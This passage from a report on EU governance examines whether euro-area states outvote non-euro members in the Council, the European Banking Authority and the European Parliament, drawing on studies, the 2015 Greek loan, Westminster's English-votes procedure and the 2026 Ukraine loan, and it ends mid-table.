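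A margin this wide is fairly new. In *At the table or on the menu*, Nagel (2021) calculated for each year from 1999 to 2016 whether the euro states could have won a vote without the support of any state outside the euro. They could until 2003, and again in 2015 and 2016. In between, they had too few weighted votes. In 2010, for example, they had 209 and needed 255.

| | 2016 | After Brexit | 2026 |
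|---|---|---|---|
| Euro states | 19 of 28 | 19 of 27 | 21 of 27 |
| Their share of the EU's population | 66.7% | 76% | 79.3% |
| Margin above the 65% threshold | 1.7 points | 11 points | 14.3 points |

In 2016 the euro area would have lost its majority if a single member the size of Portugal had not voted with the rest. Britain, the largest state outside the euro, has since left the EU, and Croatia and Bulgaria have adopted the euro.

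Nagel takes the motive for caucusing from the political scientist William Riker, who argued in 1962 that a rational coalition grows only until it can win, because every extra partner wants something in return. In the Council, that is usually a concession in the text or support on another law. By this logic, the euro states have no reason to offer Denmark anything for a vote they do not need, and the Eurogroup lets them agree in private without Denmark.

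The argument supports the idea of a euro bloc less than it seems to. The 21 euro states are six more than a majority requires, so a coalition that followed Riker's reasoning would also drop the euro members that demanded the most concessions, and would choose Sweden over Austria if Sweden demanded less. The currency matters only if euro ministers find it easier to bargain with each other than with outsiders.

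### Did they vote as a bloc?

Some diplomats say that states outside the euro lost influence. Nagel cites Rebecca Adler-Nissen's interviews, in which an official from Luxembourg told her that the Eurogroup always reached agreement before ECOFIN met, and that euro ministers were then bored in ECOFIN itself. He also cites Nicolai von Ondarza, who argued in 2013 that euro governments had responded to the debt crisis with package deals and presented them to the other states as finished. These accounts are good evidence that euro states caucused, but weaker evidence of how often this disadvantaged the states outside the euro.

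Nagel tried to measure that using Council documents. When a government cannot accept part of a draft law, its officials enter a "substantive reservation", and the documents usually record which states hold one. He searched 37,718 documents on the 1,423 laws that the Council and the Parliament completed jointly between 1999 and 2016, and found usable reservations for 303 of the laws. He counted a state as outside the winning coalition if it still held a reservation in the last Council text before negotiations with the Parliament began, and inside otherwise. On average, six states were outside.

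He tested four hypotheses:

- euro states were more likely than outsiders to be in the winning coalition;
- they had this advantage in ECOFIN, which shares ministers and subjects with the Eurogroup;
- they also had it when other ministers met, for example on transport or the environment;
- they had it during the euro crisis, which he dated from 2010.

His regressions controlled for population, the Council presidency, net payments into the EU budget and how far each government stood from the others politically. He found no evidence that any of the four had an effect.

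Before the enlargement of May 2004, euro states were 4.8 percentage points more likely than outsiders to be in the winning coalition. Nagel discounts this because the advantage appeared in agriculture, the environment and education, where the Eurogroup had no obvious role, and not in ECOFIN. After the enlargement, euro states were 5 points less likely than outsiders to be included, and in the crisis years 4.9 points less likely. Seven countries adopted the euro between 2007 and 2015, and their chances of being in the winning coalition did not measurably change when they joined. This is probably his most useful result, because it compares each country with its own past instead of with different countries.

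He attributes the findings to divisions within the euro area. His maps of who sided with whom show a north-south split that widened during the crisis, and in ECOFIN after 2004 Germany and France belonged to different groups. All the euro states were in the winning coalition together in 4% of cases before enlargement and 6% after, compared with 47% and 52% for the northern states.

This last comparison is weak evidence of a divided euro area, because the euro area had eleven or twelve members before 2004 and the northern group had three. If each state was in the winning coalition 77% of the time, Nagel's average for the whole period, and independently of the others, then three states would all be in it 46% of the time and twelve states only 4% of the time. Group size alone could produce the contrast he found, so the case for a divided euro area has to rest on the maps.

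The ECOFIN result also rests on only fifteen laws, too few to rule out a real advantage. Only a few of the 303 cases date from 2015 and 2016, so the period before 2004 is the best guide to a Council in which the euro states have a majority of their own, and it is the only period in which Nagel found them ahead. Reservations are an imperfect sign of defeat, because a state may have more of them simply because it objects more often. Germany did worst by this measure, with reservations on 59% of the laws before enlargement and 49% after, though few would call it the Council's weakest member.

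However, results from a different measure are consistent with Nagel's. Stefanie Bailer and colleagues, whose work Nagel reviews, compared each government's opening position with the outcome on 39 disputed questions of euro area reform between 2010 and 2015. Governments outside the euro came slightly closer to getting what they wanted than euro governments did, and euro membership made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for other factors.

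### Whom do negotiators turn to?

Much of a government's influence comes from conversations long before ministers meet. For *Out in the Cold*, Naurin and Lindahl (2009) studied these conversations through telephone interviews with 618 national representatives from eleven of the Council's working groups and committees, conducted in 2003, 2006 and 2009. They asked which states the representatives most often worked with to develop a common position. The first state a respondent named received ten points, the second nine, and so on. They call a state's average score its network capital.

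They wanted to know whether euro states shunned Britain, Denmark and Sweden as free-riders, as campaigners for the euro had predicted. Sweden's deputy finance minister "guaranteed" in 2003 that a vote against the euro would cost the country influence in every field, from agriculture to the environment.

States outside the euro do not seem to have lost influence. In Naurin and Lindahl's ranking, which is based on how often each state was named by the others, Britain shared the top with Germany and France. Sweden came fourth in all three years, with Denmark close behind, and both finished ahead of Austria, Finland and Ireland, the euro states closest to them in size. The three outsiders may have ranked high partly because they named one another, so Naurin and Lindahl repeated the count with answers from euro states only. On that count, Sweden still scored more than twice as high as Austria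 in 2003. Denmark and Britain scored higher on the Economic Policy Committee, the group closest to euro business, than elsewhere.

The 2003 survey also asked directly whether staying out of the euro affected patterns of cooperation. Of 129 respondents, 102 said it made no difference. But seven of the ten respondents on the Economic Policy Committee said it did, and five of those seven said it mattered only on euro-related issues. Ten people are a small sample, but their answer is plausible, because a state outside the euro has less to offer on a subject where it has no vote.

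The survey is dated, since two of its three rounds came before the financial crisis and Britain has since left the EU. It also covers officials instead of ministers. The remaining states outside the euro varied widely in the 2009 ranking, where Sweden came fourth and Romania last. A state that is popular as a partner also does not necessarily get the decisions it wants.

Neither study could cover what happens before the Commission makes a proposal. The Commission takes part in Eurogroup meetings, and if it learns there that euro ministers will not accept a rule, it may never draft it. Nagel acknowledges that his data leave out such cases, along with proposals that the Council never adopted. A non-euro state that expects to lose may also drop its objection early, and it would then appear satisfied in his data. Governments also made many of the major decisions of the debt crisis at summits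 or by separate treaty, outside the procedure he studied.

The evidence therefore suggests that euro states do not routinely dominate ordinary lawmaking. It is much less reassuring about emergencies, when euro states have the strongest reasons to act together and the least time to consult non-euro states.

### A loan to Greece and a lawsuit over clearing houses

One such emergency came in July 2015, when Greece was about to miss a payment to the ECB and needed money for a few weeks while the euro states negotiated its third rescue. Their own rescue fund could not pay out in time, so they turned to the European Financial Stabilisation Mechanism, an older fund that borrows against the budget of the whole EU. The Council could approve a loan from it by qualified majority, and the euro states had just enough population to form that majority on their own. Britain protested that governments had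 agreed in 2010 to stop using this fund for euro rescues.

The euro states got their loan but agreed to protect the states outside the euro from losses. On 17 July the Council approved €7.16 billion to Greece for up to three months. The states outside the euro received collateral for their share, drawn from profits that euro area central banks had made on Greek bonds. On 4 August the Council changed the fund's rules so that any later loan to a euro state must come with a guarantee that fully compensates the states outside the euro for any loss. Greece repaid the money later that month.

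This remedy is attractive because it doesn't change the voting rules. Non-euro states objected mainly to paying for a currency they do not use, and collateral addresses that objection without giving them a veto over a rescue. It works only where the harm is financial and can be calculated in advance.

Britain had also won a lawsuit against the ECB in March of that year, with Sweden's support. It had challenged a 2011 ECB policy requiring clearing houses that handled large volumes of euro-denominated securities to be based in the euro area. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and completes the trade if one of them fails. Much of this business was in London.

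In *United Kingdom v ECB* (T-496/11), the General Court annulled the location requirement. It held that the ECB's powers over "clearing and payment systems" covered payments but not the clearing of securities, so it did not need to rule on whether the policy discriminated against states outside the euro. The ECB could still ask the Parliament and the Council to amend its statute, which it did in 2017 before withdrawing the request in 2019. A lawsuit like this helps states outside the euro when a euro area body exceeds its powers, but a court cannot annul a law merely because euro states agreed beforehand on how to vote.

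### Two majorities at the European Banking Authority

Bank regulation has a safeguard that changes how votes count. The European Banking Authority (EBA) is an EU agency in which the national supervisors of all member states write detailed rules for banks. When the EU was preparing to make the ECB a bank supervisor, the European Commission (2012) pointed out that the ECB would coordinate the euro states' position within the EBA, and that the agency's voting rules therefore needed review. Such coordination would have built caucusing by the euro states into the system. A 2013 text from the Council of the EU called for equal treatment of states inside and outside ECB supervision.

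The solution was a double majority, which requires separate majorities among participants and non-participants. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010* (2010), as amended in 2013, the European Banking Authority (EBA) can adopt technical standards, guidelines or its budget only with the usual qualified majority of all members, a simple majority of supervisors from states under ECB supervision, and a simple majority of supervisors from the other states. The 2013 amendment also reserved at least two of the six elected seats on the EBA's management board for non-participating states.

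The outsiders in EBA votes are the states outside ECB supervision, currently the same six that do not use the euro. If none of the six abstains, four must vote in favour, so any three can block a proposal. Denmark, Sweden and Czechia, with about 6% of the EU's population, could block a guideline that the other 24 states want. The same three could not do this in ECOFIN. The EBA's *Decision on Rules of Procedure of the Board of Supervisors* (2020) weakens this blocking power slightly by not counting abstentions, so if one outsider abstains, three votes to two are enough.

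The EBA uses the rule in its everyday work. Its *List of written procedures launched between 24 April and 25 June 2024* (2024) includes a vote on securitisation guidelines, with a sheet showing each supervisor's choice, the country's population and whether that country takes part in ECB supervision. On 7 November 2025 the agency approved a technical package on bank reporting under the same rule, according to its *List of written procedures launched between 14 October and 9 December 2025* (2026).

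A double majority becomes awkward as the group of outsiders shrinks, because each remaining outsider gains power. Blocking a decision takes three of six outsiders but only one of two, and a last outsider could veto any standard the agency writes.

The 2013 amendment deals with this only in part. Once four or fewer voting members come from outside ECB supervision, a proposal needs only one of their votes, plus a simple majority of the whole board. But this weaker test applies only when the EBA decides whether a national supervisor has broken EU law or settles a dispute between supervisors. Standards and guidelines still need a majority of the outsiders, however few there are. Even under the weaker test, a sole remaining outsider has a veto. The amendment also requires the Commission to review the voting rules when the number falls to four, which suggests that its drafters saw the problem and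 put off solving it.

### The settlement that lapsed

Britain also wanted protection in the Council itself. In February 2016, four months before Britain's referendum on leaving, the EU's leaders agreed a settlement under which euro states would not discriminate against businesses because of their home country's currency, and outsiders would not have to pay for euro rescues. In return, outsiders would not obstruct closer integration among the euro states.

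The settlement included a procedure to back up these principles. If one state outside the banking union objected that a draft law broke them, and gave its reasons, ministers would have to continue discussing the matter and do what they could to meet its concerns within a reasonable time. The objector could also ask for a discussion among heads of government. The text expressly ruled out a veto, so the euro states could still have outvoted the objector, but only after discussing its concerns.

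The settlement was to take effect only if Britain decided to stay, so it lapsed after the referendum of 23 June 2016. Nobody has revived it for the other non-euro states. Fromage and de Witte describe Britain as a fierce advocate of these states' interests. Britain brought the clearing case and led the protest over the Greek loan. The six states still outside the euro have less weight and no obvious leader.

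### Bank supervision without the euro

Some states outside the euro would rather join some of its members' arrangements than stay out entirely. *Differentiated integration as symbolic politics* (Genschel, Jachtenfuchs and Migliorati, 2022) argues that states often have good reasons to rejoin policies they opted out of, and that the participants have good reasons to help them. Bank supervision is an example. The ECB took over supervision of the largest banks in November 2014 (BTA, *Banking Union Still Awaits Final Pillar as EU Pushes Deeper Integration*), and a state outside the euro can place its own banks under the same system through "close cooperation".

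The rules bind such a state, but it has no vote on the final decision, which is the reverse of the usual problem. The ECB's Governing Council makes that decision, and the treaties limit its membership to the bank's six-member Executive Board and the central bank governors of the euro states.

Regulation 1024/2013, which made the ECB a bank supervisor, gives participating states outside the euro a vote through a second body, the Supervisory Board. The Board prepares decisions, such as how much capital a particular bank must hold, and every participating state has a seat and a vote on it. Its drafts take effect unless the Governing Council, where non-euro states have no vote, objects within a set period of at most ten working days. In most cases, then, participating non-euro states have a vote at the stage that decides the outcome.

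The regulation also gives a non-euro state that opposes a draft from the Supervisory Board five working days to send its reasons to the Governing Council. The Governing Council must decide within another five working days, take the reasons fully into account and reply in writing. A state that is still dissatisfied can ask to end close cooperation with immediate effect, and the decision then does not bind it.

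The Governing Council may also object to a draft decision that the state supported. The state can challenge the objection, and the Governing Council then has 30 days to confirm or withdraw it. If the objection is confirmed, the state may declare that it will not be bound by the resulting decision, but the ECB may respond by suspending or ending the cooperation. A state can also leave without giving a reason after three years of cooperation, but it must then wait three years before returning.

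A non-euro state in close cooperation has no vote in the Governing Council, but it can refuse a decision it cannot accept and leave the arrangement, which no euro state can do. This right is hard to use when it would matter most, because leaving over the treatment of one troubled bank would alarm that bank's depositors.

Only Bulgaria and Croatia have placed their banks under ECB supervision while outside the euro. Bulgaria applied first, in 2018, according to the Martens Centre's *Bulgaria's Adoption of the Euro* (2026). The ECB began supervising banks in both countries on 1 October 2020, as they prepared to join the euro. GlobalCapital's *Bulgaria and Croatia to join Europe's Banking Union* also links the supervision to those preparations. Croatia spent 27 months under ECB supervision without a vote in the Governing Council, and Bulgaria spent 63.

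Neither country left, and neither could easily have done so, because leaving ECB supervision would have put its euro application at risk. The euro states had made clear in 2018 that they expected Bulgaria to enter the banking union at the same time as the exchange-rate mechanism, in which a currency must spend at least two years before its country can adopt the euro. The exit right would be more useful to Denmark or Sweden, which have no plans to adopt the euro, but both have so far stayed out of close cooperation.

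Shortly before Bulgaria adopted the euro, Dominique Laboureix, chair of the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing EU banks, said that the change would make little difference to Bulgarian banks because the Board and the ECB had worked with the country's central bank since 2020 (BTA, *Bulgaria's Eurozone Entry Will Bring No Disruption, Says Single Resolution Board Chair*). The larger change was that the governor of Bulgaria's central bank took a seat on the ECB's Governing Council.

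In the EBA, Bulgaria and Croatia had already moved to the participating group in October 2020, because the double majority depends on ECB supervision, not on the currency. If Denmark and Sweden also entered close cooperation, only Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Romania would remain outside. In a dispute between supervisors, the majority would then need the vote of just one of those four.

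## Why do all members of the European Parliament vote on rules for some states?

A Swedish minister cannot vote in the Council on budget rules that bind only the euro states, but Sweden's 21 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) can. Their votes count as much as those of German or Italian MEPs, whose governments must follow the rules. All MEPs can vote whenever the Parliament legislates for only some member states, including under enhanced cooperation.

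### Whom an MEP represents

The treaty articles that suspend the votes of non-participating states apply to ministers and heads of government and do not mention MEPs. The Parliament therefore follows its general rule, under which every member may vote and a majority of the votes cast decides.

All MEPs vote because, under Article 10 of the Treaty on European Union, the Parliament directly represents citizens, while governments represent their states in the Council. Article 14 calls MEPs "representatives of the Union's citizens". Before the Treaty of Lisbon, the treaties described them as representatives of "the peoples of the States", which made it easier to argue that the Swedish people's representatives should not vote on euro rules. An MEP from Sweden now shares responsibility for citizens in Spain.

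Election law only partly fits the treaty's description of an MEP's role. EU citizens may vote and stand for the Parliament in whichever member state they live in. Daniel Cohn-Bendit, a German citizen, won seats in Germany in 1994 and 2004 and in France in 1999 and 2009. But each state elects a fixed number of MEPs under its own electoral law, and national parties choose most of the candidates, so an MEP who wants another term needs support in the state where they stand.

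The Parliament has 720 seats, and MEPs from states outside the euro hold well over a fifth of them. This is slightly more than those states' share of the population, because smaller states get more seats per inhabitant.

| Subset regime | MEPs from non-participating states | Total | Share of 720 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | Poland 53, Romania 33, Czechia 21, Hungary 21, Sweden 21, Denmark 15 | 164 | 22.8% |
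| Ukraine loan | Czechia 21, Hungary 21, Slovakia 15 | 57 | 7.9% |

Some members from non-participating states have done more than vote. Sharon Bowles, a British Liberal Democrat, chaired the Parliament's economic and monetary affairs committee from 2009 to 2014, through the worst of the euro crisis. In that period the Parliament and the Council adopted a regulation that makes euro governments submit their draft budgets to the Commission by 15 October each year, a duty Britain never had. In 2012 an Italian MEP, Raffaele Baldassarre, drafted the Parliament's position on the languages of the unitary patent. Italy was then outside the scheme because it objected to the language rules.

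MEPs from outside the euro also help to supervise the European Central Bank. HowTheyVote.eu's *European Central Bank* shows that 56 MEPs from Sweden, Romania and Czechia voted for the resolution on the bank's annual report for 2025, four voted against and six abstained. Such resolutions do not bind the bank. The Parliament also has little power in other core euro matters. For example, it has no vote on whether France has an excessive deficit. Letting all MEPs vote therefore matters most where the Parliament and the Council make law together.

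All members of the Commission and the Court of Justice can also take part in decisions that affect only some states. Commissioners decide as a group, by majority, and the treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government. In November 2015 Jonathan Hill, the British commissioner for financial services, presented a plan for common deposit insurance in the banking union, which Britain had no intention of joining. A Danish or Polish judge may hear a case about the euro, and the Court's statute bars the parties from asking for different judges because of a judge's nationality. The case for including all members is stronger for these two bodies than for the Parliament, because commissioners and judges do not represent voters in states that have opted out. A separate court for the euro states might also interpret the shared treaties differently from the court for all 27.

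### The vote on the Ukraine loan

The Parliament voted on 11 February 2026 on the regulation for the Ukraine loan, which Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia do not back. There were 458 votes in favour, 140 against and 44 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Regulation implementing enhanced cooperation on the establishment of the Ukraine Support Loan*, which is compiled from the Parliament's roll calls. Czech MEPs supported the loan by 15 votes to three, with one abstention, although their government had refused to take part.

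Most of Hungary's MEPs had opposed the scheme on 21 January, when the Parliament consented to it by 499 votes to 135. Article 329(1) TFEU requires this consent before enhanced cooperation can start, as the Parliament's research service explains (EPRS, 2026). According to Telex's *EP approves €90 billion support loan for Ukraine, with Hungary opting out* (2026), the Democratic Coalition, which had won two of Hungary's 21 seats, was the only Hungarian party whose MEPs voted in favour. The MEPs of the governing Fidesz–KDNP alliance voted against, as did those of its main rival, Tisza, and the far-right Mi Hazánk.

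Excluding the Czech, Hungarian and Slovak MEPs could not have changed the result of the February vote on the loan. Without the Czech votes, the count is 443 to 137. Even if all 36 Hungarian and Slovak MEPs had voted in favour, removing their votes as well would leave 407 to 137.

Removing a group of MEPs defeats a proposal only if the group's votes in favour exceed its votes against by at least the proposal's overall margin. The 57 MEPs from the three states can therefore change the outcome only when the margin is 57 or less, and the 164 from outside the euro only when it is 164 or less. The margin for the loan was 318, but some votes are closer. In February 2024 the Parliament adopted the EU's nature restoration law by 329 to 275, a margin of 54. That law applies to every member state, but MEPs from three non-participating states could decide an equally close vote on a law that applies to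 only some states.

MEPs split much more by party in the February vote than by whether their country was participating. In the centre-right European People's Party, 92% voted in favour, as did 97% of the Socialists, while 80% of the right-wing Patriots for Europe voted against. French MEPs, whose country shares the risk of the loan, split 28 to 27 with 17 abstentions. This supports the idea that MEPs represent political views across borders instead of their governments.

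It does not remove the objection to Czech votes, though. The Czech MEPs who voted for the loan knew that the risk would fall on taxpayers elsewhere. That need not be why they supported it, since Sweden's MEPs did so unanimously although Sweden shares the risk. But Czech voters had much less reason than Swedish voters to punish their MEPs for supporting the loan.

### The case for taking the vote away

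Max Heermann and Dirk Leuffen, two political scientists, think that MEPs from states outside a regime should lose their vote on it. Heermann and Leuffen (2020), in *No Representation without Integration!*, judge the Parliament by three criteria:

- autonomy: the people who must obey a law should be the ones who make it, through their representatives;
- accountability: those people should be able to vote out the representatives who made it;
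- equality: citizens and their representatives should have equal rights.

They compare four ways of organising the Parliament's work on a law that binds only some states.

| Model | Who debates | Who votes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete representation, the present system | All MEPs | All MEPs |
| Insider representation | Members of a new assembly for the regime | Members of that assembly |
| Partial representation | MEPs from participating states | MEPs from participating states |
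| Partial representation with inclusive debate | All MEPs | MEPs from participating states |

The present system satisfies equality but violates the other two criteria. The paper recommends the fourth model, which would bring the Parliament into line with the Council's rule for enhanced cooperation. It recommends keeping this model at least until the EU has a truly European electoral system.

Their accountability argument needs some care, because a Spanish voter can never vote out a German MEP. When a law applies across the EU, though, every MEP has voters who must live under it. German savers can vote against a German MEP who supports a foolish banking rule, but a Danish MEP who supports an excessively harsh budget rule for the euro area has no voters whose government must follow it. There is some evidence that this affects votes. Heermann's *To strengthen democratic legitimacy in a differentiated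 EU, turn to transnational lists* summarises work by Léa Roger and colleagues, who found that MEPs from outside the euro were more likely to vote for new fiscal rules, knowing that these would not apply at home.

The autonomy argument depends on who counts as being under a law. Heermann and Leuffen mean the people it binds. Fossum (2015), in *Democracy and differentiation in Europe*, sets a broader standard called congruence, under which the people who make a law should match the people it affects as closely as possible. By that standard, excluding Swedish MEPs from a vote on a law for euro-area banks could make the Parliament less democratic, because the law may change where Swedish companies borrow.

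Fossum distinguishes states that have no influence over decisions affecting them from states that have influence over only some of those decisions. Partial influence is less dangerous, because the state at least receives information and can use its votes as bargaining power. Heermann and Leuffen's preferred model would give non-euro MEPs partial influence, since they would still speak on euro laws and vote on the budget and the single market. A separate euro assembly would move them closer to having no influence, which Fossum warns could happen with institutions reserved for the euro area.

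### The case for leaving it alone

Deirdre Curtin and Cristina Fasone defend the equality of MEPs. As Heermann summarises their argument, denying some MEPs a vote because of their nationality would make them second-class members and the people they represent second-class citizens. The Parliament would become a meeting of national delegates and lose its symbolic role as the assembly of a European people.

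The symbolic argument will convince mainly those who already believe that a European people exists. The argument about citizens is harder to dismiss. If only members elected in euro states voted on euro laws, a Frenchwoman who lives and votes in Prague would have no representative in those votes, even though she may keep her savings in euros and plan to move home. A French minister would still represent her in the Council.

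Another practical objection is that exclusion would change the balance between parties as well as between states. Poland's Law and Justice party supplies roughly a quarter of the European Conservatives and Reformists, one of the Parliament's larger groups. If MEPs from outside the euro could not vote on euro laws, that group would shrink far more than most others in those votes, and the decisions would shift to the left.

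*Differentiated Representation* (Curtin and Fasone, 2017) points out that federations have faced similar problems, including the United States in times of crisis and division among its states. The most extreme American case came after the Civil War. In December 1865 Congress refused to seat members from the defeated southern states, and in 1867 it put ten of those states under military rule. Only members from other states could vote on the law that bound those ten, so the case is a warning about exclusion in general more than a precedent for Heermann and Leuffen's proposal.

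A more useful American example is the House of Representatives, where delegates from the District of Columbia and the overseas territories cannot vote on the final passage of bills. In 1993 the House let them vote in the Committee of the Whole, where it considers amendments. If their votes decided the result, the House had to vote again without them. A federal appeals court upheld the rule the following year, largely because the second vote left the delegates so little power.

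The European Parliament could use the same method on laws that apply to only some member states. It already records how each MEP votes in a roll call, so it would only have to recount without the MEPs from non-participating states. On most laws, including the Ukraine loan, the outcome would be the same. But those MEPs might reasonably object that their votes would count only when they didn't change the result.

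The Parliament has discussed the problem since the monetary union was created, but Curtin and Fasone report that it took no measures to reflect states' different levels of participation. This is unsurprising, because a majority of MEPs would have to take votes away from their colleagues, and party groups would have to give up seats they may need. The Parliament probably could not restrict voting through its rules of procedure anyway, since the treaties give every MEP a vote.

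### European lists or a euro assembly

Heermann's alternative is to change how Europeans elect MEPs instead of who may vote in the chamber. If parties ran the same list of candidates in every member state, MEPs would no longer represent single states such as Sweden or Spain. Voters in the euro area could vote against any list that had supported a bad euro law. All MEPs could then vote on everything without violating any of the three criteria.

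This would make MEPs more accountable to the people their laws bind, but it would not fully satisfy autonomy. About 21% of the EU's population lives outside the euro, and those citizens would help choose every MEP who votes on euro laws. It would still be an improvement, because their influence would be more diluted than it is now and no MEP would be elected only by people outside the euro.

Electing a few MEPs from a single EU-wide constituency would make little difference. In May 2022 the Parliament proposed adding 28 such seats to the 705 it then had, so national constituencies would still have chosen 96% of its members. The plan needs the Council's unanimous agreement and approval in every member state, which it has not obtained.

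Others would give the euro area a parliament of its own. In 2014 Wolfgang Schäuble, then Germany's finance minister, and his party colleague Karl Lamers suggested forming one from the MEPs of euro states. With today's seats it would have 556 members. In 2017 the economist Thomas Piketty and three French colleagues proposed an assembly of up to 400 members, four-fifths from national parliaments and the rest from the European Parliament. They wanted it to control the Eurogroup and vote on a euro-area budget.

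The French proposal for a second assembly addresses a weakness of the Eurogroup that the European Parliament cannot easily fix, because national parliaments control most of the money at stake in a rescue. But the new assembly would need its own committees and staff, and would probably have a long dispute with the European Parliament over which laws belonged to it. Few laws concern the euro area alone, and Fossum notes that the euro area's concerns are difficult to separate from those of the whole Union. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission, rejected the idea in 2017, arguing that the European Parliament was already the euro area's parliament.

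A committee would be easier to set up. In 2012 the Commission suggested that the Parliament might create a special committee on euro matters. If only MEPs from euro states could sit on it, they would control the drafting, while MEPs from all 27 states would still vote in the full chamber. Outsiders would lose much of the debate but keep the vote, which is nearly the reverse of what Heermann and Leuffen recommend. This would preserve formal equality, but the Parliament does most of its detailed work in committee, so outsiders might well prefer the debate to the vote.

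### English votes for English laws

The British House of Commons tried a restriction of this kind from 2015 to 2021. After 1999 Scotland had its own parliament for matters such as health and schools. English members of parliament (MPs) had no say in that parliament's decisions, but Scottish MPs at Westminster still voted on English hospitals. Tam Dalyell, the MP for West Lothian in Scotland, had raised this problem in 1977, and it became known as the West Lothian question.

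On the morning after Scotland voted against independence in September 2014, David Cameron promised to deal with it. The Commons adopted the new procedure on 22 October 2015 by 312 votes to 270. It changed only the House's own rules, so it needed no act of parliament.

The Speaker, who chairs the Commons, first had to decide which parts of a bill qualified. A clause qualified if it applied only to England, or only to England and Wales, and if the devolved parliaments could make similar law for their own territory. The Speaker ignored minor or consequential effects elsewhere and gave no reasons for a decision. Withholding reasons spared the Speaker an argument over every clause, but Scottish MPs got no explanation when they lost a say.

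All MPs then debated and voted on the bill as usual, up to the last stage before final approval. At that point the certified parts went to a "legislative grand committee", where every MP could speak but only those from the territory concerned could vote. If they refused consent, the House could seek a compromise, and if they refused again, the disputed parts were dropped. On bills that applied only to England, English MPs also examined the bill line by line at the earlier committee stage. For amendments from the House of Lords and for certified regulations, the Commons held one vote and counted it twice, once for all MPs and once for those from the territory.

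An English measure therefore needed a majority of the whole House and a majority of English MPs, so each group had a veto. The European Banking Authority's double majority counts non-participants' votes separately, but Scottish MPs' votes counted only as part of the whole House. Curtin and Fasone wrote in 2017 that the British debate had never led to an actual limit on voting. That overlooks the grand committees, although no Scottish MP lost the vote on a bill as a whole.

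The Commons first used the procedure in January 2016, on a housing and planning bill, and later applied it to many bills and regulations. Most grand committees finished within minutes without a vote, and English MPs never used their veto.

The distribution of seats between the parties explains much of this. The Conservatives governed throughout the six years and won 318, 296 and 345 of England's 533 seats at the elections of 2015, 2017 and 2019, each time more than the 267 needed for a majority there. In 2017 they had a majority in England but not in the United Kingdom. The veto would have mattered to a government with a majority in the United Kingdom but not in England, such as Labour's after the elections of 1964 and October 1974. The six years therefore provide no evidence of what happens when the two majorities conflict.

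A defeat in the Commons showed the limits of a veto. In March 2016 the government tried to let local councils in England and Wales extend Sunday opening hours for large shops, but lost by 317 votes to 286. The Scottish National Party's 54 MPs decided the result by voting against. The new procedure let English MPs block a law they disliked, but not pass one over Scottish opposition. The Scottish party argued that the change would put pressure on the extra pay that Scottish shop workers received on Sundays, so it was claiming a vote for people whom the law would affect but not bind.

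The Commons suspended the procedure in April 2020 to simplify its work during the pandemic and abolished it on 13 July 2021. The government said that the procedure had added complexity and delay, and that every MP should have an equal voice in a parliament for the whole United Kingdom. The government also held 345 English seats, so it did not need the veto. Few people had missed the procedure in more than a year of suspension, which probably made it easier to abolish.

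### How far the comparison holds

England had 82% of the seats in the Commons, and the euro states have 77% of those in the European Parliament, so in both cases the larger group usually gets its way without special protection. The EU also has the asymmetry that annoyed English MPs, since Swedish MEPs can vote on laws for the euro area but nobody elected in Germany can vote on the Swedish krona.

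The main political danger of restricting members' votes at Westminster is much smaller in the EU. A British government needs a majority in the Commons to survive, and a veto for English MPs could leave it in office but unable to run English schools or hospitals. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission, but it forms a separate majority for each law, often from different groups. Excluding the 164 members from non-euro states from votes on euro laws would change some results but would not bring down a government.

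Britain's experience also supports the present system, because the EU already has something close to the English double veto when the Parliament and the Council jointly make a law for only some states. All members vote in the Parliament, but only the participating states vote in the Council. MEPs from outside the euro therefore cannot impose a law on the euro states unless most of those states' governments also want it. This weakens Heermann and Leuffen's complaint about autonomy, although a government's consent is a poor substitute for that of an elected representative, especially for citizens who voted for the opposition.

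As with Sunday trading, this protects the participants from unwanted laws, but non-participants can still help block laws the participants want. Suppose all 720 MEPs vote on a new law for the euro area. Those from euro states support it by 300 to 256, and those from other states oppose it by 110 to 54. The law fails by 366 votes to 354, even if every euro government wants it.

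## What can non-participants still block?

A government that stays out of a subset regime still votes on several decisions made before or alongside the regime's own laws, and it can block some of them alone.

### Starting, joining and paying

EU states that want to use enhanced cooperation must first ask the Commission to propose it. Under Article 329(1) TFEU, the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. If it makes a proposal, the Council authorises the cooperation after Parliament consents. All MEPs and all 27 ministers may vote at this stage. Article 329(1) doesn't specify a majority for the Council, so the default of a qualified majority applies.

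Nine states are enough to run an enhanced cooperation, but fifteen must vote to authorise it, so a group of nine needs votes from at least six states that will not join. A few non-participants cannot stop a large group. Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia, for example, have less than 6% of the EU's population and could not have prevented the other 24 states from cooperating on the Ukraine loan.

Non-participants' power to block authorisation varies by subject. In foreign and security policy, Article 329(2) requires unanimity, so any non-participating state can keep the group from forming. In parts of criminal justice, the Council does not vote on authorisation. If a proposal fails for lack of unanimity, nine or more states can notify the institutions that they want to continue, which counts as authorisation under the treaty. Twenty states used this route in 2017 to create the European Public Prosecutor's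 Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget.

Outsiders have no vote on who joins an existing cooperation. Under Article 331 in the EUR-Lex text, a state that wants to join notifies the Council and the Commission, and the Commission has four months to confirm its participation. If the Commission twice finds that the state does not meet the conditions, the state can take its request to the Council, where only the participants vote. The Commission confirmed Italy's participation in the unitary patent in September 2015. Excluding the other outsiders seems reasonable, since they lose little when one of them joins.

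Under Article 332, the participants pay for what they do together, except for the institutions' administrative costs, which all members share. Charging anything else to the common budget requires the agreement of every member of the Council, so a non-participant can veto a proposal that it help pay for something it chose not to join.

### Three laws for one loan

The Ukraine loan complied with Article 332, because only the 24 participants bear its costs. Hungary could still delay it for two months, because a different article requires unanimity for changes to the EU's long-term budget.

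The €90 billion loan was a second choice. On 3 December 2025 the Commission had proposed lending Ukraine money based on frozen Russian assets, most of which are in Belgium. According to Peters, Przetacznik and Maes (2026), in *EU support for Ukraine for 2026–2027*, Belgium wanted the other states to share the risk without limit, and the leaders could not agree. On 18 December they settled on the loan instead, backed by the EU budget's "headroom", the gap between the most the EU may ask its members to pay and what it plans to spend.

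Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia accepted this only on condition that they would owe no interest or repayments, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Hungary blocks €90bn loan for Ukraine* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising enhanced cooperation on the establishment of a Loan* (2026) describes the resulting combination of enhanced cooperation and a unanimous budget change as a last resort. The package contained three laws, each with its own voting rule.

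| Law | Treaty basis | Vote in the Council | Vote in the Parliament | Adopted by the Council |
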